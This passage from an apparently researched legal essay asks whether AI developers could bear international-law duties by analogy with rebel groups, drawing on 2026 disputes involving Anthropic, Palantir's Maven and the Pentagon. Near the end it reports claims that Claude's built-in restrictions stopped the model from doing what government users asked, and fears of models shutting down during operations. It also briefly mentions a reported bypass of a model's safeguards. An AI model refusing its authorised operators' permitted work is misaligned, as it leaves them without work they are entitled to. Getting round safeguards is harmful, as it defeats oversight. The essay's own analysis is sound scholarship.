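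The easiest claim to defend is that developers can follow rules. They have boards, managers, employment contracts, security teams and lawyers who negotiate with governments, and they are far better organized than the NLA. But this organization mostly lets them direct their own staff, while many of the duties people would want to impose concern what customers do with a model. A developer that hosts its model may be unable to cut off only the customers a rule covers, and an open-weight developer cannot recall a published model. Whether a developer can comply therefore depends on the particular duty and cannot be judged from its internal organization alone.

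The second premise is false. Organisation makes it possible for rebels to obey Common Article 3, but it is not the reason the article applies to them. If it were, the article would also apply to supermarket chains, which have clear command structures and good logistics. Any large company passes the organisation test, so the test cannot explain why AI developers in particular should have international duties.

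The first premise omits the trigger in Common Article 3, which is protracted armed violence. With that condition included, the argument no longer applies to AI developers, because they are not engaged in such violence.

A developer might have duties under the conventions if, for example, it ordered its own agents to attack a country's hospitals and power stations for months. Lawyers would have to ask whether cyber operations alone can amount to an armed conflict. The ICRC's 2025 commentary takes up this question, and Just Security calls it dispositive because the conventions' rules on warfare apply only in an armed conflict. If the answer were yes, the company would have duties because it was fighting, and a shipping firm that did the same would have them too.

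The more likely danger is that customers misuse a model, and their violence is not the developer's. Unconnected criminals who downloaded the same open-weight model would not become an organized group by using it. An agent without an operator fits the test even less well, because it has no leaders or members. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) reports that a May 2025 draft from the UN talks on autonomous weapons places humanitarian duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, but not on machines. A further question is whether software could comply with a rule in the way a group can.

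### Capability as a different trigger

The Kenya majority's test looks more promising. It is based on a capability to infringe basic human values, and governments worry about frontier developers because of what their models can do. A company whose model could help an amateur shut down hospitals might meet the test, while a supermarket chain probably would not.

However, the majority treated capability as only one part of the definition of a crime that also requires a large attack on civilians and a policy behind it. Under the ICC's rules, the policy must normally involve actively promoting or encouraging the attack. A deliberate failure to act can count only in exceptional circumstances, when it is "consciously aimed at encouraging such attack". A developer that carelessly released a dangerous model would fall far short of this standard. A test based on capability alone would be new and have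 no judicial authority behind it.

It is also questionable whether a model's capability belongs to its developer. In Kenya the judges asked what a group could do through its own members. A developer's model mostly adds to what other people can do, and after an open-weight release those people may never deal with the company. Calling this the developer's capability makes some sense while the company runs the model and can refuse requests, but much less after it releases the weights.

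The phrase is also too broad, since chemical manufacturers, dam operators and airlines can all infringe basic human values on a large scale, deliberately or through carelessness. Kaul's objection to the majority has force here too, because a test this loose brings under international law matters that domestic law usually handles well. A home state's reluctance to restrain its leading companies is still a reason for states to agree on rules, but they would have to replace the phrase with a list of specific dangerous abilities and say what each one obliges the company to do.

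Capability is the better basis for choosing which companies to bind, but their ability to comply still determines what they can sensibly be required to do. For an open-weight developer, however dangerous its model, this means duties that apply before release.

### Targeting software in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 brought technology companies much closer to the violence. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

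Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, 2026).

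Both companies would easily pass the organization test. But Common Article 3 does not apply to them, because it covers civil wars and similar conflicts, and this was a war between states. The states were the parties to the war, and the companies supplied one of them.

Suppose instead that the same software had been used against a rebel group, in a conflict that Common Article 3 does cover. According to Fortin, the ICRC's current view is that someone who supports a party becomes a party too only if they make a "direct and effective contribution" to the fighting. Their actions must also plainly show that they are pooling military resources or coordinating with that party to fight a common enemy. Helping a party build up its military capacity is not enough.

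Selling a targeting system looks like building capacity. If company engineers sat in the operations room and ran the system during the strikes, the contribution would look much more direct, but it would still be hard to show that the company was fighting an enemy of its own and not just serving a customer. The line between building capacity and fighting is not firm. Fortin finds the reference to pooling resources puzzling, since pooling sounds more like building capacity than like fighting, and finds it hard to tell whether the ICRC's position rests on state practice.

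Whether Maven's supplier became a party to the conflict depends more on who operated the system, and under whose orders, than on how well it worked. A supplier can become a party if its staff take part in the fighting, even when its targeting system works perfectly. Supplying a faulty system does not make it a party if soldiers run the system alone. The public dispute over whether the software was at fault would therefore not settle the question.

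Classification also determines who must make a group respect the law and who is responsible if it does not. The ICRC's *The risks and legal limits of involving self-defence groups* (2025) discusses this for armed civilians, who may belong to the state's side, belong to the rebels or form a new party to the conflict. Similarly, if Palantir's or Anthropic's staff worked as contractors in the American war effort, the United States would have to ensure that they followed the law. The rules of attribution determine when a state is responsible for the conduct of people outside its formal ranks. The Tadić judges addressed those rules in a separate ruling in 1999.

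Individual employees could still commit war crimes, but these usually require intent or knowledge. A party to a conflict can be responsible without either, as the ICRC's 2025 commentary stresses for Common Article 3. A state might therefore breach humanitarian law through a strike based on old intelligence, even if nobody committed a crime. A software company that was not a party would have broken no rule of humanitarian law addressed to it, even if its product had picked the wrong building.

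## Control over territory and people

Rebels who hold a region for years also govern it. The Tamil Tigers (LTTE) in Sri Lanka, the New People's Army in the Philippines and Hezbollah in Lebanon all set up courts and collected taxes, as Tan (2019) notes in *Filling the Lacuna*. An army that occupies foreign land must follow detailed rules on public order, taxation and local laws, but Armed Groups and International Law points out that civil wars have no law of occupation. Common Article 3 and Protocol II still forbid rebels to torture prisoners or sentence anyone without a fair trial, but they give far less protection when rebels close a newspaper or bar women from working.

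Under the de facto control theory, a rebel group that controls territory and the people in it owes those people human rights duties, whether or not any state recognizes the group as a government. The same idea is one explanation of why international law binds rebels at all. This section covers how much control is required, what duties follow, and whether an AI developer controls anything similar enough to count.

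### UN practice

In February 2021, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published the *Joint Statement by independent United Nations human rights experts*, in which more than forty experts wrote that armed groups exercising "either government-like functions or de facto control over territory and population" must at a minimum respect and protect human rights. To show that UN organs already act on this view, they cited a Harvard Law School count of 125 Security Council and 65 General Assembly resolutions, adopted between 1948 and 2017, that dealt with armed groups' human rights responsibilities.

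The resolutions are numerous, but their wording does not settle whether human rights law binds armed groups. *Human Rights Obligations of Armed Non-State Actors* (Bellal, 2016) reviews the resolutions of the UN Human Rights Council. In 2008 the Council called on all parties in Sudan "to respect their obligations under international human rights law", which seems to imply that the rebels had such obligations. From 2011 it often accused armed groups of human rights "abuses" instead of "violations". A 2014 resolution on Syria used both words in one sentence, describing torture in rebel prisons as a violation of humanitarian law and an "abuse" of human rights. Bellal thinks the word "abuse" lets the Council condemn what a group does without deciding whether human rights law binds it. The Council has not used the word consistently, however. In 2013 it condemned human rights violations by all forces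 in the Central African Republic.

The firmest statements come from experts, who do not speak for states. The committee that monitors the UN convention on discrimination against women wrote in 2013 that groups with an identifiable political structure and significant control over territory and population "are obliged to respect international human rights". In 2011, a commission of inquiry on Libya called it contested whether such groups have these obligations, but said it was "increasingly accepted" that groups controlling territory must respect fundamental rights. It examined the conduct of the rebels' National Transitional Council on that basis. The states on the Human Rights Council have mostly preferred wording that leaves the question open.

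Some experts also leave the question open. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, reported after a visit to Sri Lanka in 2005 that the LTTE "does not have legal obligations" under the main treaty on civil and political rights, but he thought it was still subject to "the demand of the international community" that everyone respect human rights. The 2021 experts went further than Alston, but they also asked states to help clarify and codify armed groups' responsibilities, which suggests the law was not yet clear. They added that nothing in their statement affected the groups' legal status.

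OHCHR's usual formula covers groups that exercise government-like functions *and* control territory, while the 2021 statement uses *or*. A militia that runs courts in a city where the government's police still patrol would meet the second formula but probably not the first. The second is more tempting to apply to a company because it doesn't require territory, but both formulas are about armed groups, so anyone who applies either to a software company has to explain why the company need not be armed.

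### Rights that stay with the people

The main argument for the theory begins with the people who live under the group. In 1997 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty that Alston had in mind, wrote that the treaty's rights belong to the people living in a state's territory. Geneva Call's *Positive Obligations of Armed Non-State Actors*, a report on a 2015 meeting of experts, quotes the passage: the protection "devolves with territory" and survives a change of government or the breakup of the state. From there the argument runs roughly as follows:

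1. People keep their human rights when their government loses the territory where they live.
2. The government can no longer do much to secure those rights there.
3. The armed group can respect or violate them every day.
4. Somebody must have a duty to respect them, or the rights are worth very little.
5. The group is the only real candidate, so it has the duty, and the more it controls, the more it owes.

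The Committee was writing about new governments and successor states, so the 2021 experts took its phrase much further when they applied it to rebels. Still, the first premise seems right. In *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2001), a case about northern Cyprus, the European Court of Human Rights refused to leave the inhabitants without even the minimum standard of rights. But the court could hold a state responsible there, because it found that Turkey had effective control of the area.

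The second premise is true to varying degrees. Sri Lankan police generally told Alston that they had not solved killings because the suspects had escaped into LTTE areas, where officers could not follow. Yet the government kept providing schools and health care there. A state also keeps some duties toward people it cannot reach. In 2009 the Human Rights Committee told Moldova that it must continue to ensure respect for rights in the breakaway region of Transnistria "within the limits of its effective power".

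The last step is the weakest. Tan, who supports the conclusion, warns that the need for someone to secure human rights in a place does not show that the rebels must do it. To show that they must, Tan argues that a regime with effective power takes part in international affairs and so acquires a limited international legal personality, which brings duties with it. This argument is as circular as the other arguments from personality.

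A better justification came from an expert at the Geneva Call meeting, who suggested that a group that shuts out the state and refuses its services should have to provide those services itself. On this view, the duty falls on the rebels and not on, say, a neighboring government because the rebels removed the body that used to do the job. The moral argument is strong, but, as Matos would insist, states would still have to accept the rule for it to become law.

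### Duties that grow with control

Human rights lawyers distinguish a duty to respect rights, by not violating them, from duties to protect people against others and to fulfill rights by providing things. A group of fifty fighters in the hills can refrain from torture. It cannot run a school system. Supporters of the theory therefore want the duties to depend on the group's position, and Geneva Call describes a scale with three steps that seems to be emerging from UN practice:

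- A group that controls and administers territory has duties close to those of a state.
- A group that controls territory but has no state-like structure has some human rights duties, though it is not yet clear which.
- A loosely organized group without stable control must at least respect peremptory norms, such as the ban on torture.

In February 2012, a commission of inquiry on Syria found that the Free Syrian Army did not yet control territory and that humanitarian law did not yet apply. It said that peremptory human rights norms nevertheless bind armed groups.

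Other versions of the scale divide responsibility differently. Daragh Murray, in a 2016 book on armed groups' human rights obligations, would share it between the state and the group according to the circumstances. Katharine Fortin has written about everyday civilian life under rebel rule, which continues when the fighting is far away and which humanitarian law mostly does not regulate. Fortin's 2017 book discusses the maxim that law arises from facts, which Tan also uses. Tan proposes deciding whether a group has effective power by asking whether it can assert authority, whether it has displaced the original government, and whether it exists independently of other states. The duty to respect rights then requires the least power, and the duty to fulfill them requires the most.

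Territory matters on these accounts partly because it makes compliance possible. To hold a fair trial, a group has to appoint judges, keep them independent and call witnesses, which is difficult for fighters who move camp every week. Some groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo said they would not detain enemy fighters because they could not do so humanely. By contrast, a judge from the Kurdish administration in northern Syria told the 2015 meeting that one of its cantons had eight courts of first instance, four appeal courts and a supreme court.

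Human rights law restrains those who can jail, tax or expel people who have little chance of escaping them. Rebel administrations have that kind of power and supermarket chains do not, so control also distinguishes between them, which organization could not do. Some of the experts at the Geneva Call meeting thought that control over people's daily lives mattered far more than control of land. If they are right, a body that had such power over people might qualify even without territory.

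### Objections

Lisbeth Zegveld, who wrote a leading study of armed groups' accountability, argued that human rights treaties govern the relationship between a state and the people under its jurisdiction, and were "neither intended, nor adequate, to govern armed conflict" between a state and its armed opponents. The texts mostly support this view, and states have been cautious even when they have mentioned armed groups. A 2000 protocol on child soldiers provides that armed groups "should not" recruit anyone under 18 but that states "shall" take measures to prevent it. Andrew Clapham replies that human rights rest on each person's dignity, so everyone should respect them. But if dignity is enough, control over territory is irrelevant, and even a burglar has human rights duties.

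A better defense of the theory starts from Zegveld's own premise that human rights law exists to regulate the relationship between those who govern and those they govern. If so, the law naturally applies wherever that relationship exists, including under rebels. Bellal reports that scholars generally accept this for groups that control territory or exercise governmental authority, and cites Zegveld as one of them. This is a good reason for states to extend the law, but it does not change the treaties.

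Governments also worry that giving rebels a state's duties will make them look like a state. The usual safeguard is a clause like those in the 2021 statement and at the end of Common Article 3. Such clauses probably settle the legal point, but they cannot stop a rebel leader from presenting a human rights commitment as proof of statesmanship. Geneva Call's experts suggested fitting the duties to each group's capacity, which might reassure governments somewhat. One of them also warned that a government might use the rebels' duties as an excuse to neglect its own. Some states have purposely stopped services to areas they had lost.

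Unstable control is a more practical problem, because a town can change hands twice in a month and a commander needs to know today whether the group is now responsible for the school budget. Tan complains that courts and UN bodies often refer to effective power without saying what it consists of, and so use the phrase to label a conclusion they have already reached. The International Committee of the Red Cross requires stable control before it treats a group as having human rights responsibilities, and then only "de facto". It recognizes these responsibilities partly so that it can talk with groups about matters that humanitarian law doesn't cover. The uncertainty matters much more for positive duties than for negative ones, since nobody needs to measure a group's control to know that it should not torture people.

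The duty to respect basic rights therefore has fairly strong support where a group actually governs, though states have not clearly accepted it as law. The case for duties that require more resources is weaker.

### Infrastructural power

AI developers do not control land, but some political scientists think they control something comparable. In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) describes infrastructural power as "private authority derived from control of AI's technical foundations". Weymouth calls the leading companies "digital warlords" because they decide who may use advanced AI and on what conditions, in a field where institutions are weak. OpenAI, for example, sets usage and licensing terms that apply to customers of its best systems around the world.

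According to Weymouth, Nvidia supplies 92 percent of the specialized chips in data centers, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC accounts for 65 percent of the world's contract chipmaking. Model developers face more competition, so the companies that look most like monopolists are mostly not the ones that train frontier models. Weymouth also grants that the digital warlords "do not govern populations by force". Weymouth writes about how states respond to these companies and does not claim that the companies have human rights duties.

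The analogy with rebels is strongest in a case of extreme dependence. Suppose a small country has rebuilt its public services around one model hosted abroad. The model sorts emergency calls, checks prescriptions, and decides which benefit claims reach a civil servant. The employees who used to do this work have left, and the country has no data center able to run a replacement. Then the developer changes the model, and the new version turns away most callers who speak a minority language. The developer refuses to reverse the change.

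The people affected have no contract with the developer and no vote over it, but they still have a right to health care and to equal treatment. Their government cannot secure either right quickly, while the developer could do so in an afternoon. The argument for binding rebels therefore fits fairly well here, at least for the duty to respect rights. It would be odd to say that a militia violates people's rights by closing a clinic to a minority but that a company able to produce the same result has no duty toward them.

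### Exclusive control, exit and displacement

The example still has to match the features of territorial control that made the argument work for rebels.

A rebel group that holds a town usually keeps the government's forces out. The developer in the example has exclusive control over an important tool, the model, since nobody else can alter it or switch it back, but it does not control the hospitals. The government can send officials into them, order them to disconnect the system and jail a local manager who refuses. Its police still patrol the streets, and it still governs the territory.

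A ministry can also leave an AI supplier more easily than people can leave a rebel-held town, where they may have to pass armed checkpoints. It can buy another company's model, or run an open-weight model that its developer cannot withdraw. Countries already try to limit their exposure. Germany, according to Weymouth, is developing a public-service system with OpenAI that will run in the cloud of a German company, SAP. But someone having a heart attack cannot choose another emergency line, even if the ministry can change suppliers the next year.

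The clearest difference between rebels and an AI developer is that rebels drive the government out. The developer works under a government contract, and the government can still pass laws about what it bought. The government also keeps all its human rights duties, so patients can still complain to it. Companies that run prisons or water systems under contract raise a separate question, because there the state has handed over a public task. A government that depends on the developer could still gradually lose its ability to act if trained staff leave and nobody remembers how the old system worked. It would then have authority over its hospitals but not the means to run them, which is at least a partial displacement.

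An open-weight developer has no continuing power over the patients of a hospital that runs its own copy of the model, so the control theory would give it no continuing duties to them. Its model may also let a ministry stop relying on a hosted developer. An agent without an operator might seize a hospital's computers and interfere with treatment, which would be a dangerous kind of control over people. But the theory was made for organizations that can set up courts and keep promises, and it does not explain how software could have a duty.

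### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control order that tested its control over the models it hosts. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and kept its other models available.

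Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model itself, as opposed to the chips that train it. According to Lawfare, the Biden administration briefly put model weights on the control list, but President Trump rescinded that rule after he returned to office. Lawyers at Just Security called the breadth of the new order unprecedented.

The Commerce Department restored access in stages, starting on 26 June with access to Mythos 5 for major US firms and government agencies (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, according to Stanciuc (2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*), Anthropic promised to monitor and address security risks, work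 on standards for later models, and report malicious use to the government.

In June, an official letter was enough to make Anthropic withdraw its best models from every customer, which is hard to reconcile with Weymouth's description of the leading companies as "independent centers of power that governments cannot fully control". On the control theory, rebels have human rights duties because the government can no longer compel them, and that reason did not apply to Anthropic. Anthropic also fails Tan's test of independent existence, because a state had and used authority over it. The episode does not show that every government has such power over developers, since a country that only buys access to a model would have had much more difficulty getting a similar letter obeyed.

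Foreign customers lost access to two advanced models through a decision that neither they nor their governments made. American customers regained access first. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported that Europeans called the withdrawal a "wake-up call". Adshead's *Data dive* (2026) describes a wave of EU and British measures to build up domestic technology after the United States showed that it could use an AI "kill switch". Foreign hospitals could well be as dependent as the example supposes, but the US government would then hold part of the power over them.

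This complicates any duty on the developer. If international law had required Anthropic not to cut off foreign hospitals without notice, the company would have had to choose between that duty and the American order, and it would surely have obeyed the order. A duty aimed only at the developer would therefore have protected nobody in June. To be useful, it would have to come with an obligation on the home state not to order sudden withdrawals from essential services, or at least to exempt those services from its orders.

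The withdrawal is also weak evidence of how dependent anyone was, because it lasted less than three weeks and customers could use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's. The inconvenience of losing the newest model is much less serious than being unable to run an emergency room.

### What would count as dependence

Market shares cannot settle this. A share of 92 percent shows who sold the chips, but not how long a buyer could manage without new ones. Better evidence would come from the public services themselves:

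- **Time to replace the model.** A health ministry could disconnect the system for a day and see what fails, then try to move the work to another model. If patients would come to harm before the move was complete, the ministry has no real exit.
- **Work that people can still do.** Dependence is much deeper where a hospital no longer has the staff or records to work by hand.
- **The government's power to override the developer.** A ministry that holds a working copy of the model, or whose courts can make the developer keep the service running, is still in charge.
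- **Power over individuals.** A model that drafts a ministry's letters gives its developer little hold over the population. One that in practice decides who gets a hospital bed gives it a good deal.
- **The home state's role.** The developer would look most like a rebel administration if its own government could not, or did not, direct it.

The analogy would hold if the services were essential, replacement would take too long, and neither government could in practice overrule the company. No single finding would be enough. A country might have no substitute for a model that matters only to its statisticians, or might rely on a model for emergency care but keep a copy in its own data center.

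The graduated approach suggests that the developer would not then have to pay for a health service, just as a small armed group does not have to build a university. But it could reasonably be required to give notice before withdrawing a model, hand over the data a successor needs, keep the old version running during the move, and not discriminate among the people the system serves. One of Geneva Call's experts would similarly require rebels who find working services in a territory not to hinder those services.

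Most countries could write the same terms into a purchasing contract. A direct international duty would matter mainly to a country so dependent on the model that it could no longer bargain for those terms.

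## Control over someone else's conduct

Foreign governments pay and arm many rebel groups. When such a group massacres prisoners, the survivors may want to hold the government responsible, since the rebels themselves may soon be dead, scattered or broke. Lawyers then argue about whether the government controlled the rebels' conduct, because that settles whether the massacre was the government's act. This differs from control over a town, which is a reason for giving the people who run the town duties toward its inhabitants.

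Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, whatever a state's organs, including its soldiers, judges and tax inspectors, do in their official capacity is an act of the state. What private people do is normally not. Article 8 makes an exception for people who carry out the conduct on a state's instructions or under its "direction or control". Instructions are the simple case, as when an intelligence service hires someone to plant a bomb and the person does so. Direction and control are harder to judge, because a government can sustain a rebel army for years without ordering any particular crime.

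### How much control is enough

The International Court of Justice set a strict test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). It found that the United States had financed, trained, armed and supplied the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and that for at least one period the contras could not have carried out their most important operations without this help. But the Court refused Nicaragua's request to treat the contras' attacks on civilians as acts of the United States. Even a "preponderant or decisive" part in paying the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations was not enough. The United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the crimes took place, and the contras could well have committed those crimes without such control.

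The Court therefore distinguished between having power over a group and using it. The contras' dependence gave the United States what the judges called a "potential for control", but they lacked evidence of how far it had used that potential. They had better evidence about some other attacks. In early 1984, people paid by a US agency had mined Nicaraguan ports on its instructions, and the Court held the United States responsible. It also held the United States responsible for the conduct of its own officials, who had armed and trained the contras. That support breached US duties not to use force against Nicaragua or intervene in its affairs, whoever committed the killings.

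The Yugoslavia tribunal loosened the test in its 1999 appeal judgment in the case of Duško Tadić. Some of the charges applied only in a war between states, so the prosecution had to show that the Bosnian Serb army was acting for Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. Yugoslavia had formally withdrawn its forces from Bosnia in May 1992, but it left many officers behind and kept paying their salaries. The appeals judges thought effective control was too strict a test for an organized group. They required only "overall control", meaning that the state equips or finances the group and also helps to plan or coordinate its general military activity, even if it doesn't order any particular act. They reasoned that members of an army obey their commanders, so a state that steers the commanders should not escape responsibility for what the other members do. For a lone individual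 or a loose band, they still required specific instructions.

In 2007, the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, a case about the killing of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men at Srebrenica in July 1995. It first considered whether the Bosnian Serb army had depended so completely on Belgrade that it was really an organ of the state, and found that it had not, because its leaders had "some qualified, but real, margin of independence". The Court then returned to the effective control test and required such control over each operation in which the crimes took place. It said that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but that as a test of responsibility it stretched the link between a state and the conduct "almost to breaking point".

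The Court's reading fits Article 8 better, since the article covers people whom a state controls "in carrying out the conduct" and not people whom it supports in general. But under this reading, a government can support an army that commits murder and avoid responsibility for the murders if nobody in the government directs them. The Court partly closed this gap in the same judgment by applying the Genocide Convention, which requires states to prevent genocide. How much a state had to do depended largely on its "capacity to influence effectively the action" of the likely killers, and Belgrade had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than anyone else. The Court held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide, even though its influence was too weak to make the genocide Serbia's own act.

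### Troops under someone else's command

A similar question arises when states lend soldiers to an international organization. In 2000, boys playing near Mitrovica in Kosovo found unexploded cluster bombs from NATO's air campaign, and one went off, killing a boy and badly injuring his brother. French troops led the international force in that area, and the boys' father complained to the European Court of Human Rights that France had failed to clear or mark the site. In 2007 the court rejected his case, *Behrami*, together with the case of a man whom the force had detained. The court's test was whether the UN Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the force. It found that the Council had, and attributed the detention to the United Nations. It attributed the failure to clear the bombs to the UN administration in Kosovo.

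This was a very loose idea of control, since the Security Council did not tell French patrols which fields to clear. The International Law Commission preferred a more factual test. Under Article 7 of its 2011 articles on international organizations, the conduct of a soldier lent to an organization is an act of that organization if it "exercises effective control over that conduct".

The European court came close to this position in *Al-Jedda* (2011). British forces in Iraq had held a man for more than three years without charge, and the United Kingdom argued that his detention was the UN's act because the Council had authorized the multinational force. The court found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops, and held the United Kingdom responsible. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court went further and accepted that a state and the UN could both have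 effective control of the same conduct. That case concerned Dutch peacekeepers who had sent men away from their compound at Srebrenica.

### The duty has to exist already

Under the 2001 articles, a state commits an international wrong only if the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches an obligation that binds it. Article 8 covers only attribution, so a finding of control cannot give the controller a duty that it did not already have.

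In *Behrami*, for example, the court attributed the conduct to the United Nations. That ended the case, because the UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights and so was not bound by it.

Most international rules do not bind AI developers, even when they control the conduct in question. Suppose a developer hosts a model that breaks into another country's hospital networks, and everyone agrees that the developer controlled it as tightly as any state ever controlled a militia. A state that did this would probably have violated the other country's sovereignty. No general rule of that kind binds the company, so the attack would be its act but would not breach its international obligations. Its liability would be under domestic law. There is also no settled international rule for attributing conduct to a company, since the International Law Commission wrote its articles for states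 and international organizations.

Attribution would start to matter if a treaty gave developers duties. If a treaty forbade them to attack hospitals, a developer would breach it under an effective control test only by directing an attack. Under a test of ultimate authority, it might be responsible for everything its customers did with a model it could have switched off. The drafters could avoid this choice by following the Genocide Convention and regulating the developer's own conduct, for example by requiring it to suspend an account once it learns of an attack. A court could then hold the developer responsible for failing to act without first attributing the customer's crime to it.

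### Governments and developers

States have duties under international law, so a victim might try to show that a developer's conduct was attributable to its government. A government's purchase of the developer's product is far from enough to prove this. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the contras' crimes to the United States, even though they depended heavily on its support.

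The US government's dealings with Anthropic show how limited a buyer's control can be. According to a federal trial judge's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Government agencies then stopped using its products. A company that can refuse the Pentagon's terms is not under the Pentagon's control in the sense of Article 8, even if it loses a great deal by refusing.

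Compulsion would change the analysis. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. Had he done so, the company would have been supplying the model on the state's instructions. The same would be true if officials told a developer's engineers to run a particular cyber operation. (If domestic law instead gave a company some governmental authority, Article 5 might apply.)

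A government is also responsible for its own conduct when it buys a model. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state must check whether AI it acquires can comply with the state's international obligations, and that neither secrecy nor technical complexity excuses a failure to do so. On this view, a government that puts an untested targeting model into service could break international law before the model hurts anyone.

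Pre-release access gives a government information about a model but not control over how others use it. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use its Mythos model in April 2026, and it later gave government partners access. A briefing does not make a customer's later misuse the government's act. But if officials had learned in the briefing that the model could shut down foreign hospitals and had ignored the risk, their knowledge would count against the government under the duty of due diligence.

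A release restriction is closer to real control, though only over the release. The export control order of June 2026 directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, while American customers lost access only because of how the company complied. A foreign hospital cut off by the order would not need Article 8 to complain, since the order came from a state organ, the Commerce Department. The power to stop a release does not make everything customers do with a released model attributable to the government.

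### Where a developer's control ends

The same tests are useful for thinking about developers and their models, though no court has applied them this way. A developer's control is clearest when it runs an agent itself. If its staff set the goal and choose the tools, the agent's work counts as the company's own.

The developer's control is less clear when a customer sets the goal and the developer hosts the model. According to the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect, in real time, activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene. Anthropic can also close an account. These powers give it considerable "potential for control", but in an attack on a hospital, for example, the customer chooses the target and tells the agent to break in. Under *Nicaragua*, the power to stop an operation is not the same as directing it.

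The developer does have a closer connection to the attack than the United States had to the contras, because every step runs on computers the developer owns or rents. Its position is a little like that of a state that lends out soldiers and can recall them at any time. Under *Behrami*, ultimate authority over the soldiers would be enough, and the developer would be responsible for all its customers. Under effective control, the customer would be responsible, unless the developer had joined in the planning. The second result seems more sensible, because the first would let an attacker shift responsibility to a company it was deceiving. The second result becomes harder to defend once the developer knows about the attack and keeps the account open. Even then, the developer's failure to act is a better basis for responsibility than the fiction that it chose the target.

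Many people use a model through someone else's product. A travel company might build a booking agent on a hosted model, write its standing instructions and connect it to a payment system. The developer sees requests from the travel company and may know nothing about the traveler. It can cut off the travel company, but then every traveler would lose the service because one misused it. The developer's safeguards still affect what the product can do. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic's earlier training decisions had shaped a customer's work before Anthropic knew about the problem, which it then worked with outside partners to fix.

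A customer may also retrain the model on its own data. A developer that hosts the retrained model can still refuse to run it, but may not be able to predict how the training has changed it. If an agent attacks hospitals only after a customer has trained away its safeguards, it is hard to describe the agent as acting under the original developer's direction, because the developer's main contribution was to allow that kind of retraining.

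A developer loses control over particular acts when a working copy of its model leaves its servers, and this can happen without a public release. Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security users, is an example. According to the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model after handing it to the Pentagon or a contractor. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts or see the risk scores that a monitor records, and the monitor cannot intervene. The usage policy is only a contract term, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. It also cannot update the running system, because improving the model means training a replacement, which the government and its cloud providers test before use. Although Claude Gov is a closed commercial model, Anthropic has about as little control over the Pentagon's use of it as an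 open-weight developer has over the use of a published model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its remaining control over how others use the model. The Pentagon signed a contract and comes back for the next version, while someone who downloads an open-weight model may do neither. The developer's training choices still influence how each copy behaves until someone retrains it, much as a military academy influences its graduates, but this influence does not give the developer control over any later attack.

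### The Anthropic rulings

American judges disagreed in 2026 about how dangerous such influence is. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company might "attempt to disable" its model or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May a government lawyer told the federal appeals court in Washington that the company might shut off its model at any time because of its "ideological" views.

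On 27 August, Rita Lin, the trial judge in California, struck down the designation under the first statute. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic had no such access, and held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute, a 2018 law on supply-chain security, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reads the majority as accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Stanciuc's *Appeals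 court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and that the case was still open in November.

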